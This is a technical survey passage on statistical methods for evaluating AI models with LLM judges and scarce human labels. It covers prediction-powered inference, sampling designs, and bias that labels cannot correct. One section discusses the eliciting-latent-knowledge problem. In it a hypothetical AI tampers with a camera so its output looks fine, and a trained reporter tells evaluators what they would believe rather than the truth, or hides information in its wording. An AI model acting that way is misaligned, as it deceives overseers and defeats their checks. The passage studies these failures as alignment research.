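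The squared correlation $\rho^2$ is the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's verdicts account for. More verdicts reduce the uncertainty from that share, but only more human labels can reduce the rest. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.46, so the ceiling is about 1.8, and a pool of 2,000 verdicts would already give a factor of 1.7. Simulations in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) showed the same pattern, with gains levelling off at about 10 to 20 proxy labels per trusted label.

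The ceiling rises slowly at first and then steeply:

| Correlation $\rho$ | $\rho^2$ | Largest efficiency factor | Trusted labels needed to match 200 used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.3 | 20 |

Improving a mediocre judge therefore saves few labels, while improving a very good one can halve the number needed.

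Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no scores and uniformly random trusted items, no unbiased estimator beats PPI with the best weight at any sample size, so switching to another unbiased estimator would not get past this ceiling.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Developers most need help evaluating new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues show that the saving in trusted labels is small in this case. A judge's *agreement* is the share of answers on which its verdict matches the trusted label. If agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's answers that are acceptable, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the efficiency factor is at most 2, however many verdicts the developer collects.

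A judge that passed every answer would agree with people exactly as often as the model's answers are acceptable, so it would do at least as well as the real judge. The two judges differ only on the answers that the real judge fails, so at least half of those answers must be acceptable. Most of the answers that the real judge passes are acceptable too. The share *q* of unacceptable answers is therefore at most one half within each verdict.

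The variance of the human label within such a group is *q*(1 − *q*), which is at least *q*/2. Averaged over both groups, the variance left after seeing the verdict is at least half the model's failure rate, $(1-\theta)/2$. The variance before seeing the verdict was $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is less than $1-\theta$, so more than half of the original variance remains.

If the developer uses the judge from the example, with the same two error rates, on a newer model whose true rate is 0.95, agreement rises from 90% to 94%. This is because the judge recognises acceptable answers better than unacceptable ones, and the newer model gives more acceptable answers. But 94% is below the model's true rate, and the ceiling on the efficiency factor falls from 1.8 to 1.4.

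If the judge's error rate is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the model's, the limit becomes $2/\varepsilon$. In the original example, the judge is wrong on 10% of answers and the model fails on 20%, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the limit is 4. The actual ceiling is 1.8, so a high limit doesn't guarantee a large saving.

Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI with judges that give a probability instead of a verdict. The results also apply to crowd workers or any other source of proxy labels.

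They name several ways around the limit. The most important applies to tasks where judging is much easier than doing, as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. A judge that made a tenth as many mistakes as the model would raise the limit to 20. A specialised judge could also raise the limit where there is plenty of data to train it. Developers also deploy weaker models because they are cheap, and a strong judge can save more labels on those. The theorem assumes that the developer draws trusted items uniformly at random. Other ways of choosing them might do somewhat better, although the correlation still limits the savings within each group of items.

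### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often justify an AI judge by how often it agrees with people, but the agreement rate doesn't measure the direction of the judge's mistakes. At 90% agreement, the bias in a model's measured pass rate could be as high as +10 points, if every mistake is an unacceptable answer that the judge passed, or as low as −10, if every mistake is an acceptable answer that it failed. If the judge overrates the worse of two models and underrates the better one by that much, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true pass rates are almost 20 points apart. To be sure of ranking two models 2 points apart correctly from agreement alone, a developer would need agreement above 99% for both.

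A judge can even rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge grades a true-or-false test against its own answers, and several newer models are right wherever the judge is right. These models differ from the judge only on questions the judge got wrong, and the judge marks each of those correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed either. Suppose a model's answers are acceptable 95% of the time, and a judge passes 95% of them at random. The judge agrees with the human labels on 90.5% of answers and has no bias, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are acceptable, so the correlation is zero and the efficiency factor is 1. The developer can't just trust the judge's pass rate, because confirming that it is unbiased takes as many human labels as measuring the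 model directly.

A developer choosing a judge should therefore estimate the correlation separately for each model they plan to evaluate. The correlation falls when nearly all of a model's answers are acceptable, even though agreement looks best then.

### Very small trusted samples

The ceiling assumes that the developer knows the best weight for the judge. Estimating it pays off only above the threshold that Mani and colleagues derived for normally distributed labels, $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is a correlation of 0.33 with 11 trusted labels, 0.2 with 27 and 0.1 with 102. Their exact variance, for unlimited proxy labels and a weight estimated from the whole trusted sample, can be rearranged as

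$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left[\,1-\rho^2 + \frac{1+\rho^2}{n-1}\right]$$

The large-sample guarantee that tuned PPI is never worse than human labels alone leaves out the last term, which is the extra variance from estimating the weight. For any fixed nonzero correlation, the gain $\rho^2$ stays the same as the sample grows while the extra variance shrinks towards zero, so tuning eventually lowers the variance overall. With a correlation of 0.2, tuning raises the variance by 6% at 11 labels and lowers it by 3% at 102. With a correlation of exactly zero, tuning always raises the variance, but the increase shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

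The correction increases variance by at most 10% with 11 labels and 1% with 102. Overly narrow confidence intervals are a bigger problem. The usual formula for the corrected estimate always gives a lower variance than the formula for human labels alone, even when the true variance is higher. A developer who computes both intervals and keeps the narrower one will therefore always choose the corrected estimate. In a test by Mani and colleagues on AlphaFold's predictions, with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 trusted labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

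### Planning the size of the sample

A developer planning an evaluation usually starts from the smallest difference that matters. Suppose a company will release a model only if a test shows that more than 75% of its outputs are acceptable, and the true rate is 80%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard error can then be at most

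$$S = \frac{0.05}{1.96 + 0.84} \approx 0.0178$$

where 1.96 comes from the level of the test and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call *power*. With human labels alone, the required number is $\sigma_Y^2/S^2 = 0.16/0.000319$, or 503 after rounding up.

To include the judge, Chen and colleagues set the variance of tuned PPI equal to $S^2$ and solve for *n*:

$$n \ge \frac{\sigma_Y^2 - S^2N + \sqrt{(\sigma_Y^2 - S^2N)^2 + 4S^2N\,\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)}}{2S^2}$$

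With 10,000 verdicts and $\rho^2 = 0.46$, this gives 279 trusted labels. Their rule of thumb, that a judge reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, gives 273. The original sample of 200 would have detected the difference 66% of the time with the judge's help and 42% without it. To detect a difference half as large, the company would need 1,187 labels with the judge or 2,010 without.

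For yes-or-no labels, the developer can calculate every input to the formula from guesses of the true rate and the judge's two error rates. These guesses can come from a small pilot or an earlier evaluation. A wrong guess leaves the estimate unbiased but makes the test more or less powerful than planned. The formula is least accurate below about 25 trusted labels. In one simulation with 20 labels and a judge that was right 95% of the time, it overstated the power by about 10%.

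Chen and colleagues tried the formula on three medical datasets, and two of the results are warnings. In the first, the goal was to compare the shares of two types of pancreatic cell. A strong predictor with a $\rho^2$ of 0.98 reduced the planned number of labels from 785 to 306. The rule of thumb would have given fewer than 20, but it assumes practically unlimited predictions, and there were only 500.

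In the second, the goal was to estimate the share of skin images that show melanoma, which was 1.8%. The best classifier ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless image about 83% of the time, but its $\rho^2$ was below 0.05, and using it reduced the planned number of labels only from 1,334 to 1,296. A developer estimating how often a model does something harmful but rare faces the same difficulty.

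To compare two models, the developer can have both answer the same questions. The relevant correlation is then between the difference in the two answers' human labels and the difference in the judge's verdicts on them. This correlation may be much higher or lower than the one between verdicts and human labels for either model alone, so the developer has to estimate it from questions on which people have labelled both answers.

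### Choosing which items to label

The calculations so far assume that every item is equally likely to get a human label. A developer who already has the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 outputs can use them to choose which outputs humans label. This is safe only if the developer knows each item's chance of selection and corrects for it.

Suppose people label 100 of the outputs that the judge passed and 100 of those it failed. They would accept about 93 of the passed outputs and 22 of the failed ones, or 57% overall. Plain PPI would treat these 200 as a uniform sample and estimate the true rate as 0.82 + (0.57 − 0.50) = 0.89, which is 9 points too high. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives 0.82 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.80, which is correct.

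Survey statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. In the simplest version, the developer samples each group, or *stratum*, in proportion to its size. Here that means labelling 164 passed outputs and 36 failed ones, then taking the weighted average of the human labels. The standard error is 0.021, the same as for tuned PPI on a uniform sample. Stratifying prevents the sample from containing too many passes or too many fails, an imbalance that PPI corrects for after sampling.

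If the judge gives scores, the developer can sort outputs into bins by score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much correction adds after binning. They used three datasets of human preferences and a benchmark on which 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions and people checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. With ten bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. On the preference data, leaving out the bins raised the error by 7% to 62%. However, on one dataset with 100 labels in total, five bins per type of task worked better than ten, which left most strata with only two labels each.

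Correction can still help after stratifying by topic or type of question. A judge may be accurate on factual questions and poor on open-ended ones, so *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the judge a separate weight in each stratum. For estimating an average, the method's large-sample variance is provably never higher than that of ordinary tuned PPI. But each weight has to be estimated from the labels in one stratum, so the small-sample problem begins at a larger total number of labels.

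### Labelling more where the judge is less reliable

A developer can also label a larger fraction of some strata than of others. The classical rule, *Neyman allocation*, sets the number of labels in each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its human labels. In the example, human labels vary more among outputs the judge fails than among those it passes, so the rule moves 16 labels from passes to fails, leaving 148 for passes and 52 for fails. This reduces the variance by about 4%.

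The developer doesn't know these standard deviations in advance, and guessing them from the judge's confidence is risky. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the 19 systems, it lowered the error for 13 of them. It halved the error for one system, because people had given the same label to every answer in the five lowest-scoring bins, so labels there were wasted. For another system, the judge was almost certain about the highest-scoring bin, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to 5. People accepted only 77% of those answers, and the error rose by 72%.

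Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, take this idea down to individual items. Each item *i* gets its own probability $\pi_i$ of receiving a human label, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if it receives one and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[F_i + (Y_i - F_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes up for the items that people didn't label: an item with a 2% chance of selection stands for 50 items like it. Since $\xi_i/\pi_i$ is 1 on average, the estimate is unbiased whatever probabilities the developer sets, provided none is zero. If they are all equal, it is plain PPI. The variance is

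$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac1N\left(\text{Var}(Y) + E\left[(Y-F)^2\left(\frac1\pi - 1\right)\right]\right)$$

and it is lowest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on items like *i* (strictly, the root mean square). In the example, the judge is wrong on 7% of the outputs it passes and 22% of those it fails. Outputs it fails should therefore be about 1.7 times as likely to get a human label, and the variance falls by about 6% compared with plain PPI.

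The formula can also let a single mistake by the judge have a large effect on the estimate. If the judge is confident about an item and the developer therefore gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection, the item counts as a thousand items when it is selected. If the judge was wrong about it, the average over 10,000 items moves by 10 points. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in a survey about approval of a presidential candidate. When the predictor was trained on little data, choosing people by its uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing them uniformly.

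To fix this, they mix the two sets of probabilities. The developer estimates how large the predictor's errors are, from earlier data or an initial batch of labels, and picks the mixture with the lowest estimated variance. The developer then moves the mixture towards uniform sampling in case those estimates are wrong. In the survey, the mixture was more precise than either method alone. Li and colleagues prove that it is never worse than either in large samples, as long as the estimated mixture converges to the best one. As with the weight in tuned PPI, this guarantee doesn't protect a developer whose sample is too small to estimate the mixture well.

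A simpler method may give most of the benefit. With about 250 labels per system, Liu and colleagues found that an adapted version of this method had lower error than its uniform version for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling within ten score bins for only four of them. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted human average, and adding complexity only if it improves on that.

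They also tested spending part of the budget on a pilot to learn where human labels vary. On the 19 systems, the best version averaged quotas from the pilot with quotas based on the judge's scores, and it usually beat the score-based quotas alone. But its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time, and on the preference data it helped in just one of eight comparisons.

More accurate scores for individual systems don't guarantee a better ranking, because a ranking depends on the differences between systems. Allocating labels by the judge's confidence gave more accurate scores for most of the 19 systems, but with 100 labels each it led to the wrong winner 14% of the time, compared with 10% for proportional sampling.

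Targeted labelling may help more where the proxy's reliability varies widely. Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, used language models to score the sentiment of news articles and studied how it relates to stock returns. They concentrated human labels where the models were least reliable and got an interval about half as long as human labels alone would give. Matching that with human labels alone would take roughly four times as many. Their method also combines several models and prompts, so the choice of items explains only part of the gain.

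The best items to label also depend on what the developer wants to measure. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues chose items to measure the judge's reliability, using a statistic called the intraclass correlation. Their best methods estimated this statistic up to 41% more precisely than random sampling did.

### Spending labels on the judge itself

Trusted labels can also make the judge better. Wang, Ye and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Using Large Language Models with Limited Human Data*, analyse a developer who fine-tunes the judge on *s* of the *n* labels and uses the other *n* − *s* to correct it. With unlimited verdicts, the variance of plain PPI is

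$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y - F^{(s)})}{n-s}$$

where $F^{(s)}$ is the fine-tuned judge's label. Fine-tuning lowers the numerator but also the denominator. Wang and colleagues assume that the numerator follows a *scaling law*, $a s^{-\alpha} + b$, in which *b* is the part of the error that no amount of fine-tuning removes.

If *b* is zero, the best share of labels to use for fine-tuning is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, whatever the total. Otherwise the best share shrinks as the total grows. Suppose the human labels have a variance of 1 and the judge's errors have a variance of 1/*s* + 0.5. The best plan then uses about 12 of 100 labels for fine-tuning, or about 43 of 1,000. Without the 0.5, it would use half in both cases.

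Let $R^2(s)$ be the share of the variance in human labels that the fine-tuned judge removes, or $1 - \text{Var}(Y-F^{(s)})/\text{Var}(Y)$. Wang and colleagues show that the plan beats averaging all *n* human labels only if $R^2(s)$ exceeds *s*/*n*. A developer who already has a usable judge needs a stricter test. In the running example, the judge removes 38% of the variance before any fine-tuning. If the developer used 50 of the 200 labels on fine-tuning that achieved nothing, the plan would still pass, since 38% is more than 25%, but correcting the original judge with all 200 labels would have been better. To beat that option, fine-tuning on 50 labels has to reduce the variance of the judge's errors by more than a quarter.

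Wang and colleagues fine-tune the judge to minimise the variance of its errors instead of the mean squared error, because the correction removes any constant error with no loss of precision. For example, a judge that scores every answer exactly 10 points too high has a large mean squared error, but the correction removes it completely. On a dataset of wine ratings, their method reduced the variance of the final estimate by 18% to 54%. Cross-prediction avoids splitting the labels, but the developer has to fine-tune the judge several times.

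### Pooling labels across related tasks

A company may need to evaluate dozens of related behaviours with only a few trusted labels for each. Pooling the labels might help if the same judge scores every behaviour, because its errors may follow a similar pattern. However, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, show that the obvious ways of pooling gain nothing in large samples.

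Subtracting the judge's average error over all tasks from every score doesn't help, because the developer still has to correct each task with its own labels in case the judge behaves differently there. This second correction cancels the first exactly, since shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the difference between two averages of scores. Stretching or shrinking the scores doesn't help either, because it leaves their correlation with human labels unchanged.

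Pooling can help if the relationship between the judge's scores and human labels is curved. The developer can then use labels from other tasks to estimate the curve, and use the curve to convert the judge's scores into better predictions before correcting them with the task's own labels. If the curve is wrong for that task, the correction still removes the bias, but the result is less precise. In large samples, this conversion doesn't help if the judge only passes or fails answers, because two points always lie on a straight line.

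Emmenegger and colleagues used the method to audit whether three language models answered election questions differently when told the user's race or political party. Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers under two descriptions of the user. For each task, GPT-5 mini rated how similar in meaning the answers were in all 186 pairs, and people rated 40 of those pairs. Learning the curve from the other 71 tasks gave narrower intervals than correcting each task separately.

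Not all the pairs had human ratings, so the researchers couldn't use the audit to check whether the intervals contained the true averages. They checked accuracy in a separate test, with GPT-5 mini's ratings in place of human ones and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The pooled method had the lowest error, but when the researchers also tuned the weight and had few labels per task, the intervals contained the true average too rarely. Fixing the weight at 1 improved coverage and made little difference to the error, so they used that setting for the human ratings.

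## Theory: when the bias cannot be corrected

In the running example, 200 trusted labels gave a standard error of about 2 points, and 800 would roughly halve it. The factor-of-two limit for judges no better than the model they evaluate only restricts how many labels a judge can save. A developer can still get closer to the true rate by buying more trusted labels. Other errors stay the same size however many labels of the same kind the developer buys.

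Statisticians tell the two cases apart by asking whether a quantity is *identified*, meaning that unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. If two different values would produce exactly the same data, no method of analysis can show which is correct. Trusted labels identify a judge's average error if they are correct and come from a random sample of the items in question. Without such labels, the bias may not be identified.

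### Comparisons without trusted labels

A developer with thousands of pairwise verdicts and no trusted labels might hope to estimate the judge's taste for long answers and subtract it. The natural method extends the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer *i* has a quality $\theta_i$ and a feature $x_i$, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge adds a bonus *c* for elaboration and a bonus $\kappa$ for the answer it sees first:

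$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that no number of verdicts can determine *c*. For any number $\delta$, add $\delta x_i$ to every quality and subtract $\delta$ from *c*. Each answer's quality plus its bonus for elaboration is the same as before:

$$(\theta_i + \delta x_i) + (c - \delta)\,x_i = \theta_i + c\,x_i$$

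The verdicts depend only on these sums and on $\kappa$, so every probability stays the same. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1 point. The elaborate answer may be 1 point better, with a judge that gives no points for elaboration, or 1 point worse, with a judge that adds 2 points for it. Both explanations also fit every other comparison in the pool, as long as the developer shifts the assumed quality of all the elaborate answers by the same amount.

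The verdicts determine each answer's apparent quality, $\theta_i + c x_i$, up to a constant. They also determine the position bonus $\kappa$, because the developer can show the same pair in both orders.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old and would not surprise a specialist in psychological testing. They object that developers report such corrections as if they had estimated the bias. To demonstrate the problem, they collected 48 pools of verdicts from four judges. In each pool they varied *c* over a range of 2 points, refitted the qualities each time and recorded how well the model fitted the verdicts. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places throughout, even in the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

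Software still returns an answer because developers usually add a *prior*, a term that favours small values of quality and bias. The prior selects one of the equally good explanations by attributing to bias whatever part of apparent quality rises with elaboration. This is right only if elaborate answers are no better on average. In a simulation, the correction helped when elaboration and quality were weakly correlated and did harm when the correlation exceeded about 0.45. In other configurations, this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

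Real benchmarks include both cases. LLMBar contains pairs of answers with human verdicts, and some of its subsets pair a good answer with a worse one that looks impressive. On one of these subsets, GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, but the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores. There the correction removed part of the judge's score that reflected real quality, and the judge found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

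It also made results slightly worse on Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4. That result is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 rewards detail and its ranking may share the judge's bias. The researchers fitted the LLMBar correction to the human verdicts, so that result shows that length was misleading on those pairs, but not that anyone could have discovered this from the judge's verdicts alone.

A developer can test the assumption by collecting trusted verdicts on a few pairs and turning the correction on only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as often as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues tried this with five judges and 60 pools, drawing 100 random sets of trusted pairs from each pool. With 5 trusted pairs, the test wrongly turned the correction on in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With 10 or more, it never did, although zero failures in 60 pools is still consistent with a failure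 rate of up to 6%. The test also misses many useful corrections. Where length was misleading, it turned the correction on 34% of the time with 10 trusted pairs and 59% of the time with 40.

The other remedy is to change the comparisons. The developer writes each answer in a terse and an elaborate version and assumes both have the same quality. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels out, so the verdict depends only on *c* and $\kappa$. With 40 answers in two versions each, moving *c* across the same range changed the log-likelihood by 172.7. Even with 8 answers the change was 10.8, so the verdicts were about 49,000 times more probable under the best value of *c* than under the worst.

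This design needs no trusted verdicts, but the two versions must be equally good. Xu and colleagues ensured that by adding clauses with no content. Longer ordinary answers often explain more, and someone has to judge whether the added explanation is worth having.

### Untrusted data with no limit on its errors

An AI judge that favors longer answers has a fairly simple bias, but colluding crowd workers or an attacker who alters a dataset can introduce errors of any form. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced *semi-verified learning* to study this case. The learner has a large dataset in which an unknown fraction $\alpha$ of the points come from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including points that an adversary chose to mislead the learner. The learner also has a few verified points known to come from the distribution of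 interest. The question is whether the large dataset can reduce the number of verified points the learner needs.

The bias can't be corrected without assumptions about the untrusted data. If $\alpha$ could be zero, the large dataset might look the same whatever the truth was, and all the information would have to come from the verified points.

This is consistent with PPI, which guarantees an unbiased estimate with a judge of any quality but saves no labels if the judge is useless. The guarantee assumes that the judge treats the trusted items like the others, which an adversary may not do. Suppose the annotators can recognise the 200 trusted items, label those correctly and mark everything else acceptable. The measured error is then zero, and the corrected estimate is that 100% of the outputs are acceptable, when only 80% are. More trusted labels don't help if the annotators recognise those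 items too. The developer can prevent this by collecting all the proxy labels before drawing the trusted sample at random.

Semi-verified learning is useful when the learner can assume that at least some fraction $\alpha$ of the data is real. Suppose half of a set of ratings are honest and average 6, while the other half are fake and average 9, with the same spread. Even with unlimited ratings, the learner could not tell which half is honest, but it could narrow the true average to two candidates, 6 and 9. Charikar and colleagues prove that a learner can generally reduce the possibilities to about $1/\alpha$ candidate averages, at least one of which is close to the truth. If a tenth of the data is real, about ten candidates remain.

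Choosing among the *m* candidates then takes about log *m* verified points, because the chance that a particular wrong candidate fits these points better than the right one falls exponentially with the number of points. Going from 10 candidates to 100 only doubles the number of points needed.

The chosen candidate is close to the truth but not exact. If $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the real data, the guaranteed distance is proportional to

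$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

More untrusted data does not reduce this error. An adversary can shift the average by placing fake points close enough to the real ones that they don't stand out, and Charikar and colleagues prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable even when the real data follow a normal distribution. A developer who needs more accuracy has to collect more verified points, and with enough of them, the average of those points alone is more accurate than any candidate.

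*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies how a small trusted sample can help with crowdsourced ratings. A manager wants to select nearly all the good items from a large collection, with few bad ones among them, but possibly only an unknown minority of the workers rating the items are reliable. The manager must also rate some items personally. The number depends on the share of good items and the error the manager will accept, not on the size of the collection.

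In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) find the exact fraction of reliable raters below which the ratings can become worthless. Suppose each rater answers yes or no about two random items, and reliable raters are always right. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, the others can split equally among the three wrong pairs of answers. Each of the four possible pairs then makes up 25% of the responses, and the dataset contains no information, however large it is.

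If slightly more than a quarter of the responses are reliable, the correct pair of answers to any two items makes up more than 25% of the responses. The learner can therefore rule out any pair that makes up 25% or less. Suppose this leaves only "yes, yes" and "no, no" for every two items. Then the right answers are either all yes or all no, and one trusted label shows which.

When each rater answers about *r* items, the threshold is $1/2^r$, or 1 in 1,024 for ten items per rater. This threshold is mainly of theoretical interest, because the method needs more than $n^r$ raters for *n* items. With 1,000 items and two answers per rater, that is over a million people.

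The reliable minority must also make very few mistakes. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) gives a method that trains a classifier with a fixed number of trusted labels even if 80% of the workers are adversarial. The other 20% may make random mistakes, but their chance of being wrong must be below 1 in 80 on every item. On some questions, most honest people are wrong. In one survey cited in the paper, more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg).

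AI judges may not satisfy this condition either. On some items, all nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong, so there was no reliable minority.

### Trusted labels that share the proxy's error

Trusted labels can't correct mistakes that the experts who provide them also make. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are acceptable, 20% have obvious faults and 10% have faults too subtle for either the judge or the experts to notice. The judge and the experts both pass 80% of the answers. They agree on every trusted item, so the judge's measured error is zero, and the corrected estimate is 10 points too high. If the experts' labels average $\theta + b$, the PPI estimate also averages $\theta + b$, whatever labels the judge gives.

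More labels from the same experts only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The usual diagnostics don't detect this error because the correlation between the judge and the experts is 1, which is the ideal case in the formula for the efficiency factor.

The same problem arises when developers train a model to answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow, and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. People then choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. But some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks fine. The AI must have represented the tampering in some form, since it predicted the resulting video correctly.

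The developers therefore train an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. The *direct translator* reports what the AI's own model of the situation implies. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only where people would be wrong, and the training data contain no such cases. If human mistakes do get into the training data, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces them.

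Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into two theorems. Both concern systems whose answers remain the best possible under their training objective even when conditions change. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every such system gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator.

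They illustrate the second case with code review. An engineer correctly labels a set of programs. A model trained on those labels may learn to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second theorem applies to training methods that evaluate systems only by their behaviour and don't favour one over another when they behave equally well. It shows that such methods can't guarantee honesty, but not how often they fail. Most responses to the problem aim to make training favour the direct translator.

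One reply is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. In the vault example, a person could operate the controls, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video. A developer evaluating code could similarly plant bugs and check whether reviewers find them, which at least measures how often they miss bugs of that kind. Christiano and colleagues answer that a reporter could simulate the best reasoning possible with human concepts. It would catch everything a human operator could think of, but miss tampering based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants let people check more, but the same objection applies to whatever they still cannot check.

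Another reply is to favour simpler or faster reporters. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, which needs only to find the relevant facts in the AI's own model, over the human simulator, which needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the AI's model of the world is huge and unlike a person's, translating it could be more complicated than simulating a human. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time, since the translator can reuse work the AI has already done. They could not rule out that this would succeed with the right training data.

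They also suggest comparing the reporter's answers across cases. In two nearly identical situations, tampering may be visible in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator would report the tampering only where it is visible, and a person who saw both answers might notice the inconsistency.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault example, offered prizes for further proposals and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and describes a counterexample to each. In one family, the reporter's answers must be useful to a second AI for some task. This should reward answers that contain real information about the world, but a human simulator could meet the requirement by hiding that information in its choice of words.

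These counterexamples describe possible failures that no one has observed. The center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if even one plausible situation defeats it. Some of its counterexamples also need extra assumptions. For instance, the center is unsure whether the counterexample to compressing the AI's internal state is computationally feasible. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting around their own theorem by training on evidence about a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

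### Items that the trusted sample does not cover

Trusted labels can be correct but cover the wrong kinds of items. Suppose a developer has trusted labels for 200 short answers, 80% of them acceptable, and wants to evaluate a new model that gives long answers half the time. The labels contain no information about the judge's error on long answers. If the new model's short answers are as good as the old ones, anywhere from 40% to 90% of its answers could be acceptable, and a million more labels on short answers would not narrow that range.

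If the sample contains a few long answers, the developer can *reweight* it, counting each item in proportion to how much more common its kind is among the new model's answers. Suppose 2 of the 200 are long. Each long answer gets a weight of 50%/1% = 50, and each short one a weight of 50%/99%, or about 0.5. The two long answers then determine half of the estimate. A common measure of what remains is the *effective sample size*,

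$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which here is about 8. With no long answers in the old population, the weight would require dividing by zero.

Statisticians who study cause and effect call the missing condition *overlap*. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a dilemma in studies that compare treated and untreated people. Accounting for more of their characteristics makes it more plausible that the comparison is fair, but also makes the two groups easier to tell apart, so they overlap less. Reweighting trusted labels poses the same dilemma. The weights have to reflect every feature that affects the judge's error and differs between the two sets of answers, but each added feature can make the weights more extreme.

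Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculate that reweighting needs roughly $e^D$ items, where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over the new items. Much smaller samples can fail badly, while much larger ones are accurate.

To see how quickly this grows, suppose answers have a number of independent yes-or-no features, such as whether they contain code. Each feature is present in 50% of the old answers and 70% of the new ones. The formula then gives:

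| Number of features | Divergence *D* | Approximate trusted labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 60 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 3,700 |
| 200 | 16.5 | 14 million |

No single feature changed much, but the combinations typical of the new answers were very rare among the old ones. The label requirements are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the true numbers could be many times larger or smaller. A developer who knows that only a few features affect the judge's error can ignore the others and needs far fewer labels.

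Reweighting can work even when some weights are very large. Many statistical guarantees require *strict overlap*, which limits how large any weight can be. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out that for a single normally distributed feature, strict overlap holds only if the two distributions are identical. If one bell curve is shifted even slightly, the ratio between the curves grows without limit in the tail. But for a shift of one standard deviation, *D* is only 0.5, so reweighting would need few labels. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which the reweighted estimate has infinite variance but the divergence is finite.

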